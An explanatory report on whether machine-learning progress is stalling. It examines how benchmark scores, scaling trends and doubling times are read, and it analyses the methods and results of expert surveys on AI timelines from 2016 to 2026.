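# Is progress in machine learning stalling? What researchers say and what the evidence shows

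## What "progress" and "stalling" mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants all use it. Researchers disagree about whether its progress is stalling, holding steady or speeding up. Much of that disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people use "progress" and "stalling" to refer to several different quantities, which can move in opposite directions.

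### Basic terms

Nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and slightly adjusts those strengths whenever the output is inaccurate. The trained network is called a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Because capability is hard to rank, *Data on AI Models*, a catalogue from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses training compute instead, counting a model as frontier if it was in the top ten when it was released.

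Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time someone gives it a question or task. For about a decade, developers improved models mostly by raising training compute. Since late 2024 they have also released reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering and so use far more inference compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of recent gains to this technique and to refinements after the main training run.

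As models, training data and compute grow, performance improves predictably enough that researchers call the patterns scaling laws. In a scenario paper for the OECD (a policy body of mostly rich countries), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues point out that these "laws" are trends in past data and could weaken (*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, 2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to test models. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Most claims about the pace of progress start from these scores.

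### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that machine learning is stalling may mean that models gain less capability per year than they used to, that each added unit of compute, money or effort yields less than the last, or that the field is producing fewer new ideas. Any one of these can be true without either of the others.

Computer chips are the standard example of a technology that kept improving at the same pace while the returns to research fell. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades. But *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reports an estimate that sustaining it came to require 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Each researcher achieved about an eighteenth as much, and chips kept improving on schedule because the industry kept hiring. There were still new ideas to find, but each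 took more research effort.

The same work estimates that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. At that pace, a field has to raise its research effort by about 5.5% a year just to keep its output level. It is not known whether AI research is already in this position. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the general trend probably holds for AI too, but leaves open whether the slowdown has begun or whether automating part of the research will raise productivity first.

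Yearly gains can slow even when returns aren't falling. Suppose an electricity shortage kept developers from adding computing power for two years. Each operation would yield as much as before, and researchers would have as many ideas, but models would improve less per year because computing power, the main input, had stopped growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists energy among the bottlenecks that could slow or halt progress before 2030.

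The last thing that could stall is the supply of ideas. A field could spend ten years enlarging one good design, with steady gains and steady returns, and have nothing to follow it with. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that something like this is under way. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and measured how unequally attention falls across keywords, on a scale from 0 (all equally common) towards 1 (a few crowd out the rest). Inequality was flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. New terms appeared at a higher rate after each big breakthrough, and then the rate fell. According to the paper, each breakthrough was also more capable than the one before, so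 capability rose as the field narrowed.

But the evidence for narrowing is contested. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which tracks AI research topics monthly, finds up to 408 new topics a month and a stable spread of papers across topics, and concludes that the field is broadening. The stable spread is decent evidence against narrowing but weaker evidence for broadening. The two findings may be compatible, because Lu and colleagues study all of computer science. AI's share of computer science publications rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025, so the discipline could be concentrating on AI while research within AI stays varied. Their method also treats any noun that appears in enough papers as an "idea", which is a rough proxy, and they concede that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm claim about language models.

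### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of capability is how good the best models are at a given date. The rate of progress is how much a stated measure rises per year, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. People often confuse the three. If a company announces a record score every month but each record beats the last by less, the level is rising while the rate falls. A fast rate that stays the same from year to year is not acceleration.

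Strictly speaking, progress has stalled when its rate has dropped to near zero. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this from slowing in their scenarios for 2030. In one scenario, progress largely halts at roughly today's level, and in another, it continues at a slower pace. They judged both plausible, along with continued and accelerating progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its scenarios similarly but starts at "slowed", with no separate category for a halt.

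The answer also depends on the period considered. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its combined capability index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, shows the same index rising at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Readers of the same chart can therefore reach different verdicts depending on whether they compare 2026 with 2023 or with 2025.

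Many of the figures in this debate are doubling times. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a doubling time of seven months for the software tasks that AI systems can complete, which is about 3.3x a year. A doubling time of four months is 8x a year. Over three years, seven-month doubling multiplies a quantity by about 35, and four-month doubling multiplies it by 512. Epoch AI puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5x a year, which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

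Progress with a constant doubling time looks steady on a logarithmic scale but accelerating on a linear one. Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After one year it is 8 hours, and after two years it is 64. On a linear scale, the yearly gain grows from 7 hours to 56. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, each year adds the same three doublings, so the line is straight.

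If the doubling time then lengthens abruptly to twelve months, the rate on the logarithmic scale falls by two thirds, an obvious slowdown. On the linear scale, the next year's gain is 64 hours, up from 56 the year before. "Slowing" and "still gaining more each year" are both accurate, so a claim about the pace means little unless the speaker names the scale.

Researchers mostly use the logarithmic scale for task lengths. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether a straight line or an upward bend better fits the logarithm of task length. By that standard, exponential growth counts as steady progress, and progress is accelerating only if the doubling time shrinks.

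Whether returns are falling can depend on the scale as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that frontier models gain about 0.55 units a year on a scale that they built from many benchmarks, and that this corresponds to a 7.6-fold yearly growth in task length. Set that beside compute growing 5x a year. Counted in units of the scale, each added operation yields 80% less than it did a year earlier; counted in hours of task length, it yields about half as much again. (This sum leaves out every input except training compute, so it illustrates the problem of units and settles nothing about actual returns.)

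### How steady progress can look like a stall

Benchmark scores have a quirk that causes more false alarms than any choice of axis. They cannot go above 100%.

A standard way to describe a test is to give each model an ability and each test item a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance that the model solves the item is then

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) identifies this as the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, which is a set of statistical methods for estimating test-takers' ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance is 1/2. When ability is two units below difficulty, the chance is 1/(1 + e^2), or about 12%.

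In a hypothetical benchmark, every item has the same difficulty, and the best model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year, without speeding up or slowing down, from two units below that difficulty to three above it. The table also shows the same models' results on a second test whose items are three units harder.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty (easier test) | Score, easier test | Gain in points | Score, harder test | Gain in points |
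|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | – | 1% | – |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 2% | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 5% | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 12% | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 27% | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 50% | 23 |

On the easier test, the yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 7, and would be 3 the year after. On the harder test, the same models gain more every year. These models' progress is neither running out nor taking off. The gains differ because the models are at different points on each test's S-shaped curve.

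In principle, taking the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(score/(1 − score)), undoes the distortion and turns the easier test's scores back into a straight line (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3). In practice, noise makes this unreliable near the top. On a test of 100 independent items, chance alone shifts the gap between two scores around 95–98% by about 2.5 points, nearly as much as the 3-point gain from a full year of progress in that range. By contrast, the step from 27% to 50% is more than three times the noise at that part of the curve.

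A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates better models from worse. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly half were saturated, with older benchmarks worse affected. It counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the top models all score around 40%, the paper calls this stagnation, which may come from a limit in the models, noise or faults in the test. The paper acknowledges that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart, since good estimates of the noise and the true ceiling are rare. The ceiling can be well below 100% when some of the answers in the key are wrong.

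So a curve that flattens near the top is very weak evidence of a stall. One that flattens around 50% is much better evidence, because that is where a test responds most to changes in ability, though this depends on the mix of questions. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are four units below some midpoint in difficulty and half are four units above. As a model's ability rises from one unit below the midpoint to one unit above, its score rises from 48% to 52%. The same two years of progress moved the score in the table from 27% to 73%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls these ranges of difficulty with few questions "coverage gaps" and finds that large ones are widespread across 25 popular benchmarks.

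When a benchmark is saturated, researchers usually write a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so they can't form one long trend line. Epoch AI's index avoids this problem by fitting many benchmarks onto one scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids it with its time horizon, which grades tasks by how long they take a person. Both measures rest on simplifications. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch index, say that a single number cannot really capture what a model is able to do.

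### Where the views part

Some researchers hold that progress is stalling or soon will, others that it is fast but steady, and others that AI has begun to speed up its own development. They part on four points:

1. They disagree about whether the measures of capability have been rising more slowly, at the same rate or faster in recent years.
2. They disagree about whether a higher score on those measures means a system that can do more outside the test.
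3. They disagree about how much of the gain comes from more computing power and money, and how much from better methods.
4. They disagree about how much AI tools already speed up AI research, and whether that help will feed on itself.

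## How researchers are surveyed about the pace of progress

The longest-running survey of machine learning researchers about the pace of progress is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when machines will reach various abilities, and in most rounds they have also judged whether progress in their own area has sped up. The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded and how the organisers combine thousands of estimates into one date.

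### Who gets an invitation

AI Impacts sends its surveys to people who recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the procedure, for the 2023 round. The survey's organisers collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers and found 20,066 email addresses in those papers and other sources. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, they shuffled the list, offered the first 1,003 people $50 for taking part, and invited the next 1,003 without payment (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the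 organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They sent the main invitations on 15 October, followed up with four reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October.

| Round | Invitations | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 352 | above 15% |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 20,066 (18,459 delivered) | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

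The 2016 count comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the eligible authors, because they were sharing the address list with another survey. The number of invitations for that year is an estimate based on the number of answers and the response rate. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. The organisers dropped 472 answers from the 2024 round because they had invited the respondents by mistake.

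The 2023 response rate excludes emails that bounced. With all 20,066 addresses included, it was 14%, so the fall to 10% a year later may be a little smaller than it looks.

### From three numbers to one date

Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and each person estimated when machines would be able to do four of them. The survey also randomly assigned people to different versions of the larger questions. One version asked 1,714 people when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 people estimated the date of full automation of labour (FAOL), meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

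Each respondent also saw one of two question wordings throughout the survey. Under the "fixed-probabilities" wording, respondents gave the number of years until they thought the chance of the event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Under the "fixed-years" wording, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and (for HLMI) 40 years.

Both wordings produce three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and describes waiting times that can't be negative. The curve F_i(t) is the probability person i gives to the event happening within t years. They then average the curves of all n people:

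F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

This date is not the typical respondent's own date. In a hypothetical group of three, one person thinks the chance that the event hasn't happened yet halves every 10 years, another thinks it halves every 20 years, and the third thinks it will never happen. Their 50% points are 10 years, 20 years and never, so the median is 20 years. The averaged curve reaches 50% only after 29 years, because the third person's probability stays at zero. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an online forecasting exercise, uses the median of the individual medians, which would be 20 years here.

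Smaller decisions about how to process the answers also affect the results. In 2022 the organisers recorded "never" as the latest year that anyone else gave, but in 2023 they recorded it as 100 million years. Changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2059 to 2060, so both dates are still cited.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats both fitting and averaging as judgement calls. In his reanalysis of the 2023 data, which merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of experts gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048. The standard method, using the HLMI answers alone, had produced a 50% chance by 2047. Both are fair summaries, but they would give readers very different impressions. AI Impacts published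 new charts and open-source code for the 2023 data in December 2024, so others can now check how much such choices matter.

### Three ways to ask about pace

The most direct question is about past progress. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said whether it had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time there. They could answer from experience, without needing any skill at forecasting.

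But their time there is often short. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a median of five years. A typical respondent in October 2023 was therefore comparing the two and a half years since spring 2021 with the two and a half before that. The later period included the launch of ChatGPT. Recent events are also easier to remember, which probably pushes answers towards "faster in the second half" whether or not progress sped up.

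The question doesn't specify a scale, so progress that doubles at a constant rate can look like a speed-up to one respondent and a steady pace to another. The result only measures the share of respondents who report a speed-up. That share could fall from one round to the next even if progress were still getting faster, because fewer people noticed.

A companion question asks what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the respondent's area has covered since they joined it. If someone has worked in the area for T years and puts the fraction at f, the remaining time at the same pace is T × (1 − f)/f. For example, 20% in five years implies another 20 years. Three people answered zero, which the organisers replaced with a tiny positive number to avoid dividing by zero. Because the calculation assumes a constant pace, it can't show whether the pace has changed.

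Another approach is to repeat a forecast and see whether the predicted date changes. This measures how much progress surprised researchers more than how fast it was. The date would stay the same if progress accelerated or stalled exactly as they had expected. An earlier date means that researchers saw more progress than they had expected, or decided that less remained to be done.

Portfolio reports that the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. That 27-year drop overstates how much the forecast changed, because eight of those years had already passed by 2024. The expected date moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042.

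Some surveys ask whether present methods are enough to reach human-level AI. People often cite a "no" as evidence that progress is stalling. I think this is the most common misreading of these surveys.

A researcher can believe that language models lack some essential ingredient and still expect them to improve quickly for years, or expect someone to find the ingredient soon.

The news site Cybernews ran a small online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The poll defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 52% of respondents said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% said it already exists or will arrive within five years. Those shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents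 must have given both answers, which means they saw a need for a breakthrough but weren't predicting a long stall.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023, researchers' forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2116, 69 years later than their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2024 the gap was 56 years. The gap is surprising because the two sound like nearly the same event. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Respondents were randomly assigned one question or the other, so differences between the two groups can't plausibly explain the gap.

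Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the difference between the HLMI and FAOL answers. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the HLMI question. The FAOL question came after several others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through concrete cases may make people more cautious. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some respondents may have pictured physical work only when the question was about occupations, or may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, though they were told not to.

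Forecasts also depend on whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities. In 2023, the forecast from respondents given fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, compared with 34 years for those given fixed years. The organisers don't know which wording is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

The surveys can still be used to track changes. If a wording adds 30 years to every answer in every round, it doesn't affect the difference between rounds. From 2022 to 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, and both moved earlier again in 2024. But from 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Because the results for the two wordings moved in opposite directions, they provide little evidence of any shift in opinion over those six years.

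### Who doesn't answer

With a 15% response rate, the answers alone barely narrow down what the whole group thinks. If 60% of respondents say that progress has sped up, the true share could be anywhere from 9%, if every non-respondent disagrees, to 94%, if every one agrees. Neither extreme is likely, but relying on the 60% figure requires good reason to think that respondents and non-respondents hold similar views.

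In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's summary of the 2023 round, a reader argued that the respondents probably don't represent AI researchers as a whole, because those who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

Grace replied to objections of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The survey invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the content. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe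 was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

She also argues that 15% is a normal response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

These are good answers to the charge that worried researchers dominated the survey, but they are less reassuring about its findings on pace. The invitation did mention AI progress, so researchers excited by the subject may have been more likely to take part, even if they had never thought about extinction.

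The organisers found that some groups were less likely to respond than others. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others did, so correcting for their lower response rate would bring the forecast forward. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond. Women were 66% as likely, but they made up only about a tenth of the group, which limits the effect on the totals.

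The 2024 round looks weaker on some of these counts. Its response rate was lower, and the organisers excluded 23% of the answers. Grace had criticised O'Donovan and colleagues in an FAQ for apparently excluding 20%, but the 2024 exclusions at least have a clear reason.

### Missing laboratory staff and old answers

Companies that build frontier models publish less at academic venues than they used to, so a mailing list of published authors misses many of their staff. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 round think these staff are probably under-represented. Researchers at these companies see unreleased models and may know more about the current pace of progress than anyone else, but their careers, and often their money, depend on continued progress.

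The absence of AI company staff from these surveys probably makes the forecasts later. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, an AI company, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The gap between company staff and academic researchers could be much smaller than this gap with the public. Another bias may make the forecasts earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field's potential.

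Survey results can also be out of date by the time they are published. Researchers answered the latest ESPAI in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled every seven months, it grew eightfold in those 21 months. The 2024 round can show how opinion changed after 2023, but not whether researchers in late 2026 think progress has stalled.

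### Panels, interviews and quick polls

ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so its forecasts may change because different people answered, as well as because researchers changed their minds. It is encouraging that in 2023, authors from the two original conferences answered very similarly to the full sample. Surveying the same people again is a stronger check. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 with respondents from the 2016 survey, and also surveyed a new group of authors. Of 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, 524 took part. Re-contacting people shows whether they have changed their minds, but only if they are willing to answer twice.

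The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction.

Many of LEAP's questions have answers that can be checked later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a wave from spring 2026 in which panellists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which describes pace far more directly than a predicted date in the 2040s. However, METR added a new model to the measurements on 8 May, before the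 wave had closed, so early and late respondents may have worked from different information.

Other LEAP questions describe whole scenarios, such as "rapid" progress by 2030, and no single measurement can show whether they happened. For these, the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that the scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the original report presented as a 23% probability of that scenario happening.

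Those are different quantities. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. An expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone agrees might also answer 23%. Readers pointed this out, and according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had changed the report by 21 November 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixed the wording, but the answers still don't distinguish experts' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about other experts.

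Interviewers can ask what a researcher means by "progress" and follow up on vague replies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites interviews that Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson conducted with AI researchers about whether advanced AI could speed up the field. Interviews take too long to cover thousands of people, so they are better for learning why researchers disagree than for counting how many take each side.

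Quick online polls are inexpensive to run and provide current results. Cybernews finished collecting answers on 9 October 2026, and news coverage followed within weeks, but with 103 respondents the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points even if the sample were random. The AI Futures Project's survey is open to anyone, and its participants' median date for HLMI was 2030, far earlier than ESPAI's. Its definition of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks, which explains some of the difference, but self-selection among participants probably explains more. One advantage over ESPAI's distant dates is that the AI Futures Project checks its forecasts after a year. Participants' forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue growth.

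## What researchers have said about the pace, 2016 to 2026

Asked directly in surveys about past progress, most researchers say it was speeding up. Forecast dates, which are less direct evidence, hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved about 17 years earlier over the next two and a half years. Many researchers also doubt that present methods can reach human-level AI, but that is a separate question from whether progress is slowing.

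### The direct question

In spring 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their careers (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing 2013–2016 with 2010–2013. In those years neural networks became the dominant approach in image and speech recognition, a change that nearly everyone in the field would have noticed.

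Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Faster in second half | Faster in first half | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% | 23% |

If many areas had begun to stall, more people should have chosen the first half. More did in 2022 than in 2016, but they were still fewer than one in five, and their share didn't grow in 2023. The fall from 67% to 56% looks too large to be due to chance, but the later rise from 56% to 60% may be noise. Even if every respondent answered this question, random variation in who took part would typically shift the difference between those two rounds by about 2 points.

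Grace and colleagues take the answers as a sign that progress accelerated over respondents' careers. That is the natural reading, though the bias towards recent events may account for part of the majority. Asking the same question in a field that has improved steadily would help to show how much. The 2023 answers also came about a year before the first reasoning models, so they can't be used to judge the pace in 2025 or 2026.

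In 2023, respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance each area had covered. At an unchanged pace, their answers implied a median of 19 more years, but the direct forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 24 years. The longer forecast is odd because most respondents reported acceleration, which should bring the time below 19 years. One possible explanation is that HLMI requires every area of AI to reach human level, including the slowest.

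### Reading the forecast dates

The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%, for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL).

| Survey | HLMI date | Years away | FAOL date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a 37-year wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which puts it in 2059. The 2022 date used here is that original one rather than the revised 2060. Portfolio reports the 2024 dates.

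If researchers learned nothing between two surveys except that HLMI hadn't arrived yet, their date for it should move slightly later, so an unchanged date doesn't mean that the field is progressing exactly as expected. The 2016 respondents put a 10% chance on HLMI within nine years. By December 2024 that period was almost over, and nearly all of the 10% had to move to later years. A rough calculation from the 2016 figures suggests that this alone would move the 50% date about five years later, from 2061 to 2066. The 2024 date of 2042 is 19 years earlier than the original date and 24 years earlier than the adjusted one.

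The forecast date can also change because different people answer the survey. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. That 44-year gap is larger than the total drop in the expected wait between 2016 and 2024, so a modest shift in the mix of respondents could visibly change the headline date.

### 2016 to 2022: little movement, some of it later

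In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues re-contacted the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. They report in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that 84 replied, 49 of whom they could match to their earlier forecasts. The group's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened the expected wait from 46 years to 57.

The fact that HLMI hadn't arrived can explain only about two of those 14 years. The rest looks like disappointment. But the group had only 49 people, and the change was not statistically significant. The people who replied were also less likely than those who didn't to have studied in Asia (14% against 29%), which probably made the group's dates later in both years. This can't explain the shift, though, because the same people answered both times.

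Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new group, whose date for HLMI was 2060. They compare this with a 2016 date of 2058, though Grace and colleagues had published 2061 from the same 2016 answers. Grace and colleagues averaged the individual curves. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two numbers that define a curve, its shape and its scale, and drew a single curve from those medians. This gives less influence to extreme answers, such as those from a few people who expect HLMI in 500 years.

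The choice of method changes the HLMI date by only three years, but it can matter more for other forecasts. Grace and colleagues reported that the 2016 respondents expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. Zhang and colleagues give 2059 for the same respondents, probably because they used a different method. A difference between dates in two papers may therefore reflect the statistical methods rather than what researchers expect.

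Zhang and colleagues describe the move from 2058 to 2060 as stability, but it can also be read slightly more pessimistically. Researchers in 2016 forecast HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2019 group forecast "human-level" machine intelligence, which only requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. They therefore gave a slightly later date for an easier target. That agrees with the answers of the 49, although neither result is strong on its own.

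The same 2019 respondents were much more hopeful about particular tasks. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2016 date, and they also gave earlier dates for assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top 40 song. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may explain the change for novels. A researcher could reasonably think that these models had brought novels much closer without bringing surgery any closer, and the date for "every task" depends on whichever task is automated last.

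The 2022 survey also gave mixed results, with a slightly earlier forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and a much later one for full automation of labor (FAOL). Of 18 tasks that had also appeared in the 2016 survey, respondents in the later rounds gave 15 a later date than in 2016 and three an earlier one. On its face, this is the best evidence in the series that researchers saw progress falling short of expectations.

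But part of this shift comes from the survey's design. Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 task in the list, including any that AI could arguably do already, and the answer format only allows future dates. If people in 2016 expected AI to do a task by 2020, people in 2022 had to give a later date whether or not AI had already mastered it. The long-range forecasts for occupations are less affected. Those for surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson all moved later than in 2016, and only the one for AI researcher moved earlier.

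Forecasts of human-level AI had been moving later in the wider literature as well. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the subject since 1972. Most of the combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but the usual range for surveys since 2016 was 2040 to 2070. This shift is surprising because deep learning was booming at the time. Changing definitions probably explain some of it, because Grace and colleagues deliberately made HLMI more demanding than the target in an earlier survey they had drawn on.

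### 2022 to 2024: much sooner

The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shrank by 1.3 years per calendar year between 2016 and 2022, by about ten years per calendar year between 2022 and 2023, and by about five between 2023 and 2024.

The 2023 shift is unlikely to be an effect of question wording. Even with the fixed-years wording, which yields later dates, the forecast reached 50% after 34 years, compared with 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022. Grace and colleagues also found the change statistically significant for both HLMI and FAOL among people given the fixed-probabilities wording.

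Forecasts for concrete tasks, such as folding laundry, changed much less. Of 32 tasks with identical wording in 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date came forward by one year. Most of these tasks were forecast to be under ten years away, so one year is a sizeable share of the wait, but still well below the 35% cut in the wait for HLMI. It seems that researchers revised their general sense of where AI was heading more than their forecasts for specific tasks.

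This revision implies less about the rate of progress than its size suggests. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's index puts the speed-up in measured capability at around April 2024, but by the end of that year researchers were revising their dates about half as fast as before. If the dates closely tracked the rate of progress, the larger revision should have come later, so they seem to reflect how surprised researchers were.

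The forecasts kept moving earlier from one survey to the next, which is also puzzling. Someone who expects to shorten a forecast again next year already has a reason to shorten it today, so good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. The repeated shifts could mean that developments kept exceeding reasonable expectations, or that researchers were too slow to take them into account. We can't tell from the surveys which is right, because different people answered each time.

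Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but their views on whether a sudden take-off would follow it barely changed. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at everything within two years of HLMI, and a 20% chance of explosive technological improvement in the same period. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent also gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

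The 2024 round also asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, and support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Opinion may have shifted further by autumn 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a poll in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Both polls asked about preferences, but respondents would have little reason to want a slowdown if progress had already slowed.

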